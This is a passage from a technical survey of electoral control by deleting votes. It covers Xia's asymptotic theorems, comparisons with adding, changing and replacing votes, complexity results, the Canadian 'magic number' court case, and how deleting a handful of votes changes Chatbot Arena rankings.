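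Xia deals with this by comparing the program's answer with the true number, which can't be smaller. If the program's answer is 0 or infinite, the true number is the same. If the answer is of order √n, the limits make no difference in a large election, because the number of votes of each kind grows in proportion to n and eventually exceeds the number of deletions needed. For example, a kind of vote that each voter casts with probability 1% appears about 10,000 times among a million votes. If the program's answer is of order n, the true number is either infinite or between that answer and n, and so also of order n.

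### A rule for which the theorem fails

Xia also gives an artificial rule with a different answer. There are two alternatives, a and b, and b wins if it leads a by at least n^γ votes, where γ is fixed between ½ and 1. Otherwise a wins.

If γ = ¾ and 100 million voters toss fair coins, the lead has a standard deviation of 10,000, but b needs a lead of a million to win. So a wins almost certainly, and electing b takes about a million deletions, which is a hundred times √n and a hundredth of n. As the electorate grows, the number of deletions becomes a larger multiple of √n and a smaller fraction of n.

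Copying ballots can change the winner under this rule. With 16 voters, b needs a lead of 8, so it loses if it leads 10 to 6. With 16 copies of every ballot, b leads by 64 and needs exactly 64, so it wins. The rule treats all voters equally, so equal treatment isn't enough for the theorem to hold.

### The chance that a given budget is enough

The 2012 theorem does not give the probability that a chair who can delete only B votes will succeed. *The Impact of a Coalition* (Xia, 2023) estimates this probability and drops the assumption that all votes come from the same distribution.

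The newer model, called semi-random, starts with a set of allowed distributions, all of which must give every ranking at least some fixed positive probability. An imaginary adversary assigns one of these distributions to each voter, choosing the assignment that makes the chair most likely to succeed. The voters then draw their votes independently. The adversary represents the worst case and is separate from the chair, who acts only after the votes are drawn.

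One of Xia's examples has three alternatives, here called a, b and c, and two allowed distributions:

| Ranking | First distribution | Second distribution |
|---|---|---|
| a over b over c | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| a over c over b | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| b over c over a | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| c over b over a | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| b over a over c | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| c over a over b | 1/12 | 1/4 |

If every voter draws from the first distribution, a leads b by about n/6 points under Borda. With 10,000 votes, the lead is about 1,667 points, and each deletion reduces it by at most 2. If half of the voters draw from each distribution, all three alternatives have the same expected score, because the average of the two distributions is uniform. A small number of deletions is then much more likely to change the winner.

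The 2023 paper is mostly about voters who change their own votes. Its main text states the bounds only for them, and the results for deletion are in the appendix. The appendix distinguishes "effective" control, where the chair's goal is not met before the deletions, from plain control, which also counts elections where the goal is already met.

| Event | Rules | Probability in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
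| Goal not yet met, and at most B ≥ 1 deletions meet it | Scoring rules, instant-runoff, ranked pairs, Schulze, maximin, Copeland, Bucklin, plurality with runoff | Of order min(B/√n, 1) |
| Goal not yet met, and at most B deletions meet it | Every generalized scoring rule | At most of order min((B + 1)/√n, 1) |
| Goal met after at most B deletions, or without any | Same rules as in the first row | At least a positive constant |

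The first row doesn't cover Copeland when a tied contest is worth nothing. The first and third rows also require the uniform distribution to be an average of the allowed distributions, as in the example. The proof of the upper bound in the second row assumes that the winner changes, so it works only for effective control. The appendix also states this bound for plain control, but that can't be right, because with uniformly random votes and no deletions, c already wins about one election in m, however large n is.

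The coin-flip election illustrates the first row. With 10,000 votes, there is about a 4% chance that b isn't winning but the chair could make it win by deleting ten votes. With a million votes, that chance is only 0.4%, and the chair needs 100 deletions to raise it to 4%. In this example, the probability is about 0.4 · B/√n when B is much smaller than √n.

We can treat an election as a point whose coordinates are the numbers of votes of each kind. Random variation spreads elections with n votes over a cloud about √n wide. The elections in which deleting B votes can change the winner form a layer about B thick, next to the boundary between two winners. If the boundary passes through the middle of the cloud, the layer contains about B/√n of the cloud. If the boundary is at a distance of order n from the middle, that share is exponentially small.

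The chance of success therefore grows gradually with the budget, and √n is not a sharp threshold. In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) had proved a similar result for groups of c√n voters who vote strategically. Their chance of success rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as c grows.

In an optional further stage of the semi-random model, a second adversary changes up to a fixed share of the votes after the voters have drawn them. Xia proves that the chance of success for the rules in the first row is then at least a positive constant for every B ≥ 1, even if the share is tiny. One percent of a million votes is 10,000, which is ten times the standard deviation of the lead in the coin-flip election. The second adversary can therefore create a near-tie that the chair can break with a single deletion.

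### Is complexity a weak barrier?

According to *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners* (2025), much of the research on control rests on the belief that complexity is a robust barrier against strategic behaviour. Xia concluded in 2012 that complexity "might merely be a weak barrier". The argument is that a chair knows something about the number of deletions needed without computing anything or even looking at the votes.

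This argument doesn't weaken the hardness results for these rules with unweighted votes, because those results require an unlimited number of alternatives. When the number is fixed, as in the theorem, the chair could already find the exact minimum in polynomial time by Lenstra's method.

The number of deletions also depends on which of the four cases applies, which the theorem doesn't determine. For uniformly random votes over m alternatives and common rules, Xia notes that the deletion number is 0 with probability about 1/m for the constructive goal and (m − 1)/m for the destructive one. The 2012 paper leaves open how often it is infinite. Under most common rules, the constructive number can be infinite only if no voter ranks c first. With five alternatives and 100 uniformly random votes, the chance of that is about one in five billion.

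Outside such simple models, the chair needs to know whether c is expected to tie with the leader. A poll would need about 40,000 respondents for 50.5% support to be two standard errors above 50%. In an election with a million votes, that difference of half a percentage point raises the typical number of deletions from under a thousand to about ten thousand. A chair who knows every vote can see the size of the lead without a poll or the theorem.

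Xia acknowledges that the theorem gives no convergence rate, so it is unclear how many voters are needed for the four cases to appear, but suggests that the results work well for political elections, which have many voters and few alternatives. Even the coin-flip election raises doubts about this. To be 99% sure that the deletion number is 0 or in the √n range, β has to be about 40. With a million votes, the √n range then runs from 25 to 40,000 deletions, and the range of order n starts at 25,000. The two ranges overlap unless there are at least about 2.6 million votes. The upper limit of 40,000 is much higher than necessary here, since the lead almost never exceeds 3,000, but the theorem uses the same constant for both ends.

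For more complicated rules, the constants in the proof are much worse. With five alternatives there can be 120 kinds of vote, and the 1986 theorem's upper bound on the number of deletions is then at least 14,400 times the largest gap. For a gap of √n, this bound is more than the total number of votes in any election with up to 200 million votes. The true number of deletions is probably far smaller, but the proof doesn't show this. The constants in the 2023 bounds may also grow exponentially with the number of alternatives.

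Simulations give some reason to expect the √n scale in much smaller elections too, although they model strategic voting rather than deletion. *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting* (2010) found that under instant-runoff, a group of about √n voters could elect a randomly chosen alternative roughly half the time. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (2009) found that under a veto rule, k voters succeeded with a probability close to 1 − ⅔e^(−k/√n), which is about 75% for √n voters. Rothe and Schend did run experiments with deletion, but they didn't look for the smallest set of votes to delete, so their results can't test the scale.

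The assumption that voters choose independently may matter more than the constants. Real voters respond to the same news, so their support for a candidate can rise or fall together. Suppose a's support in a two-way race is equally likely to be anywhere from 48% to 52%, and a million voters then choose independently. The chance that b isn't winning but 1,000 deletions would elect it is about 1%, compared with 34% if the voters toss fair coins. The lead is now usually of order n, and is typically about 20,000 votes. In such elections the chair's main obstacle is the number of voters to remove, which a better algorithm can't reduce.

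## How does deleting votes compare with adding, changing and casting them?

Someone who can't delete enough votes might bring in new voters or persuade existing ones to vote differently. In Xia's framework, deleting a vote subtracts its vector from the totals, casting a new vote adds its vector, and changing a vote subtracts the old vector and adds the new one. The minimum number of votes needed can differ greatly between these methods, even in the same election.

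### Who acts and what counts

Xia defines five other minimum problems alongside vote deletion:

| Problem | Who acts | What the minimum counts | Can the goal be out of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting votes | The chair | Votes removed | Yes |
| Adding votes | The chair | Votes taken from a given pool | Yes |
| Coalitional manipulation | A group of strategic voters | Votes they cast on top of everyone else's | No |
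| Bribery | A briber | Votes changed | No |
| Margin of victory | Nobody in particular | Changed votes that produce a different winner | No |
| Minimum manipulating coalition | Existing voters | Changed votes, if all who change prefer the new winner | Yes |

The last column is for common rules, because under a rule that always elects the same alternative, no method can change the winner. Enough new votes can outweigh the old ones, and a briber can change every vote if necessary. But a chair who can add votes only from a given pool may fail, because the pool may contain no useful votes. Coalitional manipulation amounts to adding votes from an unlimited pool that contains every ranking, so the smallest coalition that succeeds is the same size as the smallest number of freely chosen votes that would have to be added.

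The margin of victory is the number of changes needed to stop the current winner. The minimum manipulating coalition can be larger, because its voters must want the change. In the nine-vote election under plurality, a has 4 votes, b has 3 and c has 2. If one of a's voters switched to b, b would win, so the margin of victory is 1, but that voter ranks a first and has no reason to switch. The two voters who rank c first prefer b to a, and b wins by 5 to 4 if both switch, so the smallest coalition that can elect another alternative outright has two voters. With only two alternatives, majority rule allows no such coalition, since everyone who prefers the loser already votes for it.

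### What each method costs

Suppose a leads b by 50 to 40 under plurality. Deleting one of a's votes narrows the lead by one, and so does adding a vote for b. Changing a vote from a to b narrows it by two. Ending a's sole lead therefore takes 10 deletions, 10 additions or 5 changes, and electing b takes 11 deletions, 11 additions or 6 changes.

Making an alternative win takes many more deletions when it has several strong rivals. In the earlier plurality election, one alternative had 21 votes and ten others had 20 each. Electing one of the ten took 11 deletions because the chair had to reduce every rival separately. Two additions are enough, since each new vote for the favourite gains on all the rivals at once. Changing one vote from the leader to the favourite also works.

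Here are the numbers for electing c in the nine-vote election:

| Rule | Deletions | Free additions | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Borda | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Condorcet | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Under the Condorcet rule, making a chosen alternative win never takes more additions than deletions, provided the added votes can rank the alternatives in any order. Elkind and colleagues prove this by replacing each deletion with a new vote that ranks the chosen alternative first. The new vote improves that alternative's margin over every rival by one, and a deletion improves any margin by at most one.

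This isn't true of every rule. Suppose 11 voters each veto a different one of 11 alternatives. Deleting the vote against c leaves c as the only alternative without a veto, so c wins. Making c win by adding votes instead takes ten, because each of the ten rivals needs another veto.

Under any scoring rule, however, changing votes never takes more votes than deleting them. Suppose that deleting a set S of votes makes c win alone. If a briber instead changes every vote in S to rank c first, each changed vote gives c at least as many points as it gives any rival. So c leads each rival by at least as much as if those votes had been deleted, and still wins alone. To stop d, the briber finds a rival r that has at least as many points as d without the votes in S, and changes those votes to rank r first.

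The same argument works for the Condorcet rule, but not for rules under which an extra vote that ranks c first can make c lose.

These numbers measure how many votes each method takes, not how hard it is. Keeping ten people at home may be easier than persuading five to vote differently, and someone who can do only one of these gains little from knowing that the other takes fewer votes.

### Deleting a ranking and adding its reverse

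Deleting a ballot changes every pairwise margin in the same way as adding its reverse, which is the same ranking read from bottom to top. If the ballot ranks x above y, deleting it lowers the margin of x over y by 1, and so does adding the reverse, because the reverse ranks y above x.

In the nine-vote election, the chair can make a the Condorcet winner by deleting two votes for b over c over a, or by adding two votes for a over c over b:

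| Contest | Original result | After two deletions | After two additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 4–5 | 4–3 | 6–5 |
| a against c | 4–5 | 4–3 | 6–5 |
| b against c | 7–2 | 5–2 | 7–4 |

The last two columns have the same margins. Therefore, under any rule that finds the winner from the margins alone, deleting votes is equivalent to keeping all of them and adding votes from a pool that contains the reverse of each ballot. The only exception is that a chair who deletes votes must leave at least one. These rules include Condorcet, Borda, maximin, Copeland, Schulze and ranked pairs.

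Plurality results depend on more than the pairwise margins. Deleting a vote that ranks b first, c second and a third takes a point from b, whereas adding the reverse vote gives a point to a. For scoring rules in general, deleting a ballot is equivalent to adding its reverse only if the scores are reversed too, which is why the lists of easy rules for adding and deleting mirror each other.

For rules based on margins, then, the two problems differ only in which votes are available, and that can decide whether the chair succeeds. Suppose the chair wants c to be the Condorcet winner, and the pool contains nine more voters with exactly the same rankings as the first nine. Only two voters in the pool prefer c to b, so adding voters can't overturn c's 7–2 loss to b. Deleting six voters is enough to make c the Condorcet winner, because the election contains seven ballots that rank b above c. The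 pool contains the reverses of only two of those seven.

A fast method for adding votes would also solve the deletion problem under these rules, since the chair could apply it to a pool containing the reverse of each ballot in the election. A fast method for deleting votes wouldn't necessarily solve the adding problem. To turn an adding problem into a deletion problem, one would put the reverses of the pool's ballots into the election, along with other ballots to restore the original margins, but the chair could then delete those other ballots too.

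### Why the difficulty differs

Under the Condorcet rule, the three methods affect the favourite's margins differently:

| Action | Margin over a rival ranked above the favourite on the old ballot | Margin over a rival ranked below it |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the ballot | +1 | −1 |
| Change it to put the favourite first | +2 | 0 |
| Add a ballot with the favourite first | +1 | +1 |

When added ballots can rank the alternatives in any order, every added ballot ranks the favourite first, and the order of the others does not matter. If s of the n original voters support the favourite in its worst head-to-head contest, it needs n − 2s + 1 additions to win every contest, or none if this number is negative. The alternative that needs the fewest additions is therefore the maximin winner, as Elkind and colleagues show.

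Deleting and changing votes both require choosing among existing ballots, and both problems are NP-hard. But changing a ballot never reduces any of the favourite's margins, so finding the fewest changes is a covering problem, and a greedy method like the one for approval voting comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum. For deletions, no fast algorithm can guarantee any approximation factor unless P = NP.

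Elkind and colleagues construct a 29-voter election that shows how much the minus sign in the table can cost:

| Number of votes | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a over b over c over d |
| 2 | a over c over d over b |
| 1 | a over b over d over c |
| 8 | b over c over a over d |
| 8 | c over d over a over b |
| 8 | d over b over a over c |

Alternative a loses to each of its three rivals by 16 to 13. Changing one vote from each of the three large groups to rank a first makes a beat each rival by 15 to 14. Making a win by deleting votes takes 12 deletions. Every ballot in the large groups ranks two rivals above a and one below, so deleting it raises the sum of a's three margins by 1. The sum starts at −9 and must reach at least 3, because a must beat each rival by at least 1. Deleting four ballots from each large group achieves this.

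| To become the Condorcet winner | Deletions | Free additions | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| b | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| c | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| d | 12 | 12 | 6 |

Alternative b needs the fewest deletions to become the Condorcet winner, but a needs the fewest additions or changes. Young's rule therefore elects b, while maximin elects a. The example refutes a 2008 claim that counting changed votes gives the same winner as Young's rule.

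The comparison is less consistent under scoring rules. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor prove that manipulation is easy whenever the number of different scores stays bounded as alternatives are added. 3-approval is one such rule, although deletion is hard for it. Borda uses a different score for every position, and manipulation under it is NP-complete. The strategic voters put their favourite first, but they must also share out the lower positions among the rivals so that none receives too many points.

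In bribery, the briber first chooses which votes to remove, as in deletion, and then what to put in their place. Hemaspaandra and Schnoor find that, despite this second choice, bribery is easy for exactly the same pure scoring rules as deletion and NP-complete for the others.

Bribery and vote deletion can differ in difficulty when the problems change slightly. Both are easy under the rule that subtracts two points for last place and one for second to last. If some voters refuse all bribes, bribery becomes NP-complete, but deletion stays easy when some votes are protected. Prices can also make bribery harder. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra show that bribery with a different price for each voter is still easy under 2-veto but becomes NP-complete under 3-veto. Their 2-veto result corrects an earlier claim that this case was NP-complete.

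### Replacing votes

*Controlling Elections by Replacing Candidates or Votes* (Loreggia, Narodytska and colleagues, 2015) studies a chair who deletes some votes and adds the same number from a pool. Such replacement fits a body with a fixed number of seats, such as a parliament, and may attract less attention because turnout stays the same.

A chair who replaces votes must take the new ones from a pool and, unlike a briber, can't choose how they are cast. If a leads p by 5 to 4 under plurality and everyone in the pool votes for a, replacing votes can't help p, but deleting two of a's votes would make p win.

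Loreggia and colleagues show that replacing votes to stop an alternative from winning is easy under every scoring rule. The chair can consider each rival r and each number j of replacements in turn, deleting the j votes that help the target most against r and adding the j votes from the pool that help r most against the target. The choice of deletions doesn't affect the choice of additions.

Making an alternative win by replacing votes is easy under plurality and veto, but hard under Borda, approval voting, and t-approval when t is at least 3 and at most three less than the number of alternatives. By 2021, 2-approval was the only case still open in a large table of results on adding, deleting and replacing votes. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra extended the matching method for deletion to prove that this case is easy. Original votes become edges of weight 1 and votes from the replacement pool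 become edges of weight 0, so a maximum-weight matching keeps as many original votes as possible. An extra vertex ensures that the matching selects the right number of votes.

A worked example shows how a fixed number of votes can limit the chair. Five voters approve bc, ab, ab, pb and pb, and the pool of replacement votes contains ac, ac, bc and pa. Replacing the first three votes with ac, ac and pa gives p and a three approvals each and b and c two each, so p shares the win. But p can't win alone, because five votes always contain ten approvals. Only three available votes approve p, so each of its three rivals could have at most two approvals, which would bring the total, including p's three, to at most nine.

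Replacing votes requires the chair to add exactly as many votes as were deleted, and this requirement can also make an easy problem harder. Under the scores 2, 1, …, 1, 0, both adding and deleting votes are easy. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2022), in *Insight into Voting Problem Complexity Using Randomized Classes*, prove that replacing votes under this rule is equivalent to a graph problem. The graph's vertices form two groups, with edges only between the groups and some of the edges coloured red. The task is to decide whether the graph has a perfect matching, a set of edges that pairs up all the vertices, with exactly k red edges. In both problems, the difficulty comes from having to match a number exactly.

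A fast randomised algorithm for the matching problem has been known since 1987. Its yes answers are always correct, and repeating it makes a wrong no extremely unlikely. The chair can therefore solve the replacement problem in practice, even though the 2022 paper does not show that it is in P. When the paper appeared, it had been an open question for 40 years whether the matching problem could be solved quickly without randomness.

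### Several actions at once

An attacker can add and delete different numbers of votes, and can also change the set of candidates. Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra give the example of someone who suppresses some voters, attracts others and brings in a spoiler candidate in the same election. In their model, the attacker has a separate limit for each kind of action.

Deleting and adding votes together can succeed where the same deletions or additions alone would fail. In the nine-vote election, one deletion is far too few to elect c under plurality, and two additions only tie c with a. Doing both elects c, because deleting a vote for a and adding two for c leaves c with 4 votes and the others with 3 each.

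A combined attack is hard to plan if any one of its actions is hard to plan, since the limits on the other actions may be zero. It may also be hard when each action is easy on its own, because the actions might interact. *Multimode Control Attacks on Elections* nevertheless gives fast algorithms that plan combined attacks perfectly under several voting rules. Xia's four-case theorem also covers attacks that combine several operations on votes.

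### Do any two kinds of control coincide?

Researchers have recently studied when two kinds of control succeed on exactly the same inputs. This is a stronger condition than being equally hard, because equally hard problems can still have different answers. If two kinds of control meet it, a proof about one also applies to the other.

The standard list has 44 types of control, which differ in the action, the goal and the treatment of ties. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton found seven pairs that coincide under every voting rule. In 2023 Carleton, Chavrimootoo and colleagues proved in *Separating and Collapsing Electoral Control Types* that there are no others when voters submit rankings. None of the seven pairs involves deleting votes, because all of them involve splitting the voters or the alternatives into groups for a preliminary round.

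Particular voting rules may have further coincidences. Chavrimootoo, Clingerman and colleagues (2026), in *Axiomatic Tools for Separating Electoral Control Types, with Applications to Concrete Systems*, look for general conditions that decide the matter. Three of their results bear on vote deletion:

- The constructive and destructive goals never coincide, under any rule. With one voter, one alternative and no deletions allowed, exactly one of the two goals is met.
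- Counting a shared win as a win makes no difference to which inputs allow success exactly when the rule never elects more than one alternative. The Condorcet rule is an example.
- Under any rule that elects an alternative whenever a majority ranks it first, deleting votes and deleting alternatives are incomparable ways to elect someone. Each sometimes succeeds where the other fails.

Two small elections prove the third result. If two voters both rank a over b, deleting alternative a elects b, but deleting one of the votes doesn't. For the other direction, suppose two voters rank a over b over c over d, and one ranks d over a over b over c. Deleting the first two votes elects d, but deleting any two of d's rivals doesn't, because two of the three voters still prefer the remaining rival to d.

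For the destructive versions under approval voting, Carleton and colleagues show that whenever deleting at most k alternatives can stop someone from winning, deleting at most k votes can too, but not the other way round. This is weaker evidence of the power of deleting votes than it seems. Removing a rival doesn't change anyone else's approvals, so deleting alternatives never stops an approval winner. It meets the goal only when the target wasn't winning in the first place, and then no deletions of either kind are necessary.

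This work doesn't compare deleting votes with adding them, because an adding problem includes a pool of votes that can be added and a deletion problem doesn't. For rules based on margins, the reversal argument still connects the two by constructing the pool from the ballots.

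## How many deletions change real results, and can votes be protected?

In some real contests, deleting a few votes would change the result. Courts have to consider this possibility when they find invalid ballots in a close election, and researchers have found that a few deletions can change public rankings of language models. Votes tend to go missing a whole box or polling place at a time, which makes the chair's problem harder but also gives a defender specific boxes or polling places to guard.

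### The "magic number" in court

In the Canadian federal election of May 2011, Ted Opitz won the district of Etobicoke Centre by 26 votes out of 52,794. The runner-up, Borys Wrzesnewskyj, asked the courts to annul the result because of irregularities such as missing registration certificates. Nobody alleged fraud. A judge in Ontario set aside 79 votes and annulled the election. In *Opitz v. Wrzesnewskyj* (2012), four of the seven Supreme Court of Canada judges restored 59 of those votes. That left at most 20 invalid votes, fewer than the lead of 26, so Opitz kept the seat. The three dissenting judges counted 65 invalid votes and would have annulled the election.

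Both sides applied the "magic number" test, under which a court annuls an election if the number of invalid votes is at least the winner's lead. For plurality, the destructive deletion number is the lead over the runner-up, here 26. Deleting 26 of Opitz's votes would only produce a tie, but a tie is enough under both the test and the unique-winner convention. The remedy is also destructive, since annulment leads to a new election and doesn't give the seat to the runner-up.

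Unlike a chair, a court can't choose which votes to delete, and because the ballot is secret, it doesn't know whom the invalid votes were for. The test therefore assumes that they all went to the winner. If there are fewer invalid votes than the deletion number, they can't have changed the result, but if there are more, they may have.

The majority called the assumption "highly improbable" and said the test favours the challenger. They used the test because nobody had offered a reliable statistical alternative that kept the ballot secret, and they left open whether a later case could adopt a more realistic one. I-CONnect's commentary *Canadian Election Administration Goes to Court* argues that this ambivalence weakens the decision as a precedent.

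A rough calculation suggests that the assumption is improbable. If each of the 79 votes was equally likely to be for Opitz or for Wrzesnewskyj, the chance that Opitz got at least 26 more of them is about 0.2%. For the dissenters' 65 votes, it is below 0.1%. The chance would reach 5% only with about 250 invalid votes. However, real invalid votes come from a few neighbourhoods that may strongly favour one candidate, so the true chance could be higher.

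### Two votes out of 57,477

Chatbot Arena is a public ranking of language models. A user enters a prompt, two models answer it, and the user picks the better answer or declares a tie. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) analysed 57,477 of these votes released by the project. Deleting two of them, or 0.003%, changed the top model.

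The ranking uses Bradley–Terry scores. Each model i has a score θᵢ, and the probability that it beats model j is

1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model whose score is 3 higher than its opponent's has about a 95% chance. The scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. With these scores, each model's expected number of wins equals its actual number, counting a tie as half a win.

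Deleting surprising votes therefore changes scores the most. Suppose a model had a 95% chance of beating a weak opponent but lost. Deleting that vote removes 0.95 expected wins and no actual ones, so the model's score has to rise until its expected wins equal its actual wins again. Deleting a loss to an equal opponent removes only 0.5 expected wins, so the score rises less.

There are about 1.65 billion pairs of votes in the data, too many to delete each pair in turn and recompute the scores. Huang and colleagues use a faster search to test whether the set of the top k models can change:

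1. Choose one model in the top k and one outside it, starting with the pair whose scores are closest.
2. For each vote, estimate how much its deletion would change the gap between the two scores. A linear approximation gives this without recomputing the scores.
3. Delete the votes with the largest estimated effects, up to a chosen limit.
4. Recompute all the scores exactly and check whether the two models have changed places. If not, try the next pair.

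On a personal computer, this takes less than three minutes for about 50,000 votes.

Step 4 checks each change exactly, so every reported change is real. But the search can miss smaller sets of deletions, because step 2 adds up the effects of single deletions and some votes matter much more together than separately. The reported numbers are therefore upper bounds on the deletion number. For the top model on Chatbot Arena, the true minimum is either 1 or 2. For the top 10 and the top 20, the search found a single deletion that changes which models are included, so the minimum is exactly 1.

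In both deleted votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much lower-ranked model. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4-0125-preview or GPT-4-1106-preview was originally first. Deleting a model's losses raises its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved up from second place. The researchers had a newer model, GPT-5.1, compare the answers, and it chose the GPT-4 answer both times. The two votes may well be unusual, but that alone doesn't justify discarding them.

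The same search gave these results for other rankings, including two from sport:

| Ranking | Votes or matches | Deletions that changed first place | Share | Square root of the number of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human judges | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% | 240 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% | 331 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% | 223 |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% | 173 |
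| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% | 102 |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% | 156 |
| MT-bench, AI judges | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% | 49 |
| ATP tennis | 278 | 6 | 2.2% | 17 |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% | 58 |

Xia's theorem doesn't cover Bradley–Terry scores, but √n is still a useful comparison. All but one of the rankings needed fewer than √n deletions, and most needed far fewer. Two likely reasons are that only some of the votes involve the leader or its closest rival, and that the best competitors in a large field are often nearly equal. When the researchers removed every vote involving the second-placed model on Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took 38 deletions instead of 2.

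MT-bench was the most robust of the language-model rankings. The researchers suggest that its 80 carefully designed questions and expert human judges separate the models more clearly, although it also compares only six models.

Deleting random votes is much less likely to change the winner than deleting chosen ones. Deleting a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, left the same model on top in 77 of 100 trials. In every other ranking, the leader stayed first in all 100 trials. Chatbot Arena also has a more cautious ranking, in which models share a place if their confidence intervals overlap, but 29 deletions were still enough to change which models were in first place.

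### Deleting whole groups

In Etobicoke Centre, the 59 restored votes came from four polling divisions. Division 426 accounted for 26 of them, the same number as Opitz's lead. If those 26 had been the only invalid votes, they would have been just enough to annul the election.

In deletion by groups, each vote belongs to one group, and the chair must delete either the whole group or none of it. Members of a group may vote differently, so a group can't be treated as a single weighted vote. *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) proves that, when the total number of deleted votes is limited, deciding whether the chair can make a chosen alternative win under plurality is NP-complete. Without groups, the chair could solve the problem by counting votes.

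The exact-cover proof for 3-approval adapts easily to both this limit on deleted votes and a limit on deleted groups. Each triple becomes a group of three voters, one for each of its elements. One more group contains all the votes for p, which the chair wants to elect, plus enough votes for the elements to give every alternative the same total. The chair can't delete this last group, because p would have no votes left, so it has to delete groups whose triples contain all 3q elements. It can do this within a limit of 3q votes, or of q groups, only if those triples form an exact cover.

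With the triples abc, cde and def from the earlier example, the last group has two votes for p and one each for a, b and f, so all seven alternatives have two votes. Deleting the groups for abc and def removes six votes and elects p. If aef replaces def, the chair has to delete the groups for all three triples, which contain nine votes, although six deletions would be enough if the chair could delete votes one at a time.

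When votes are deleted in groups, plurality resembles approval voting, because one deletion can lower several rivals' scores. If groups also contain votes for p, plurality can even reproduce the Condorcet rule. Each ranked ballot becomes a group with one vote for p and two votes for every rival ranked above p. The group then puts p one vote ahead of each rival ranked below it and one vote behind each rival ranked above it. So p wins the plurality election alone exactly when it is the Condorcet winner among the corresponding ballots.

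The approximation result for the Condorcet rule therefore also applies here. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for electing an alternative by deleting groups under plurality can guarantee a number of deletions within any factor of the minimum. Kellerhals and colleagues leave the approximation question open in their model, where a tie for first counts as a win and deleting everyone always succeeds.

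In that model, bundles can overlap, and the limit applies to the number of voters the chair removes directly. A bundling is mutual if, whenever removing x also removes y, removing y also removes x.

| Bundles | Electing an alternative | Stopping an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual, at most two voters | Easy | Easy |
| Mutual, at most three voters | NP-hard | Easy |
| Separate groups of any size | NP-hard | Easy |
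| Mutual, any size, overlaps allowed | Hard even with two alternatives | Hard even with two alternatives |
| Not necessarily mutual, at most three voters | Hard even with two alternatives | Hard even with two alternatives |

Going from two voters to three is like going from 2-approval to 3-approval. In both cases, pairs lead to a matching problem and groups of three lead to an exact cover problem.

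Stopping an alternative from winning is still easy with separate groups when the limit is on deleted votes instead of deleted groups. For each rival, the chair can build a table, one group at a time, showing the most that the target's lead over that rival can be reduced by deleting one vote, two votes, and so on. Sorting the groups is no longer enough, because a large group may use up the limit without reducing the lead by much.

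### Deletions with different prices

Some voters are harder to keep from voting than others. Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Coalition Tactics*, give each voter a deletion cost and the chair a total budget. They study parliamentary elections, where each voter supports one party and only parties above a threshold share of the vote enter parliament. The chair wants an allied group of parties to reach a target share of the votes cast for the parties that enter, and may also want a favoured party to have a certain share of the allies' votes.

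A polynomial-time algorithm provably decides whether the budget is enough, with or without a threshold and for both goals. Votes for the same party differ only in cost, so once the chair decides how many to delete from a party, it is best to delete the cheapest ones. The algorithm uses dynamic programming to avoid trying every combination of how many votes to delete from each party.

One example has 75 voters and a 15% threshold. The allied parties have 20 and 10 votes, and the opposition parties have 25 and 20. The allied party with 10 votes is below the threshold, so the allies have 20 of the 65 votes that count, or 31%. Suppose the allies need half.

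If every deletion costs 1, the cheapest plan is to delete 11 voters from the opposition party that has 20 voters. That party then has 9 of the remaining 64 votes and falls below the threshold, while the small allied party, with 10, rises above it. The allies now have 30 of the 55 votes that count. Without a threshold, the chair would need 15 deletions. If that opposition party's voters cost 3 each, it is cheaper to delete 15 voters from the party with 25, even though that takes more deletions.

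Choosing which opposition parties to delete is much harder than choosing which voters to delete. When a party disappears, its voters move to their next choices, so the effect of each deletion depends on which other parties remain. The model also uses vote shares instead of seats, so it ignores how each country allocates seats.

### Guarding some of the groups

An election authority may be able to guard only some ballot boxes. Yin and colleagues modelled this as a game under plurality. A defender first chooses a limited number of voter groups to protect. An attacker then attacks a limited number of groups, deleting the votes of any that are unprotected. The defence succeeds if no attack can change the winner.

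With two alternatives, the defender should protect the groups in which the winner has the largest leads. Yin and colleagues showed that finding a defence is NP-hard when the number of alternatives is unlimited. Dey, Misra and colleagues (2019) proved that it is NP-complete with only three alternatives under every scoring rule. It is also hard with three alternatives under the Condorcet rule.

A small plurality election shows why three alternatives are enough:

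| Group | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c | a's lead over b | a's lead over c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 14 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| 2 | 15 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| 3 | 14 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 28 | −10 | −28 |
| Total | 58 | 46 | 28 | 12 | 30 |

Alternative a wins. Suppose the defender can protect two groups and the attacker can attack any number. The attacker will delete every unprotected group among the first four but keep group 5, because it helps a's rivals. Alternative a then stays ahead of b only if the protected groups' leads over b add up to at least 11, and ahead of c only if their leads over c add up to at least 29.

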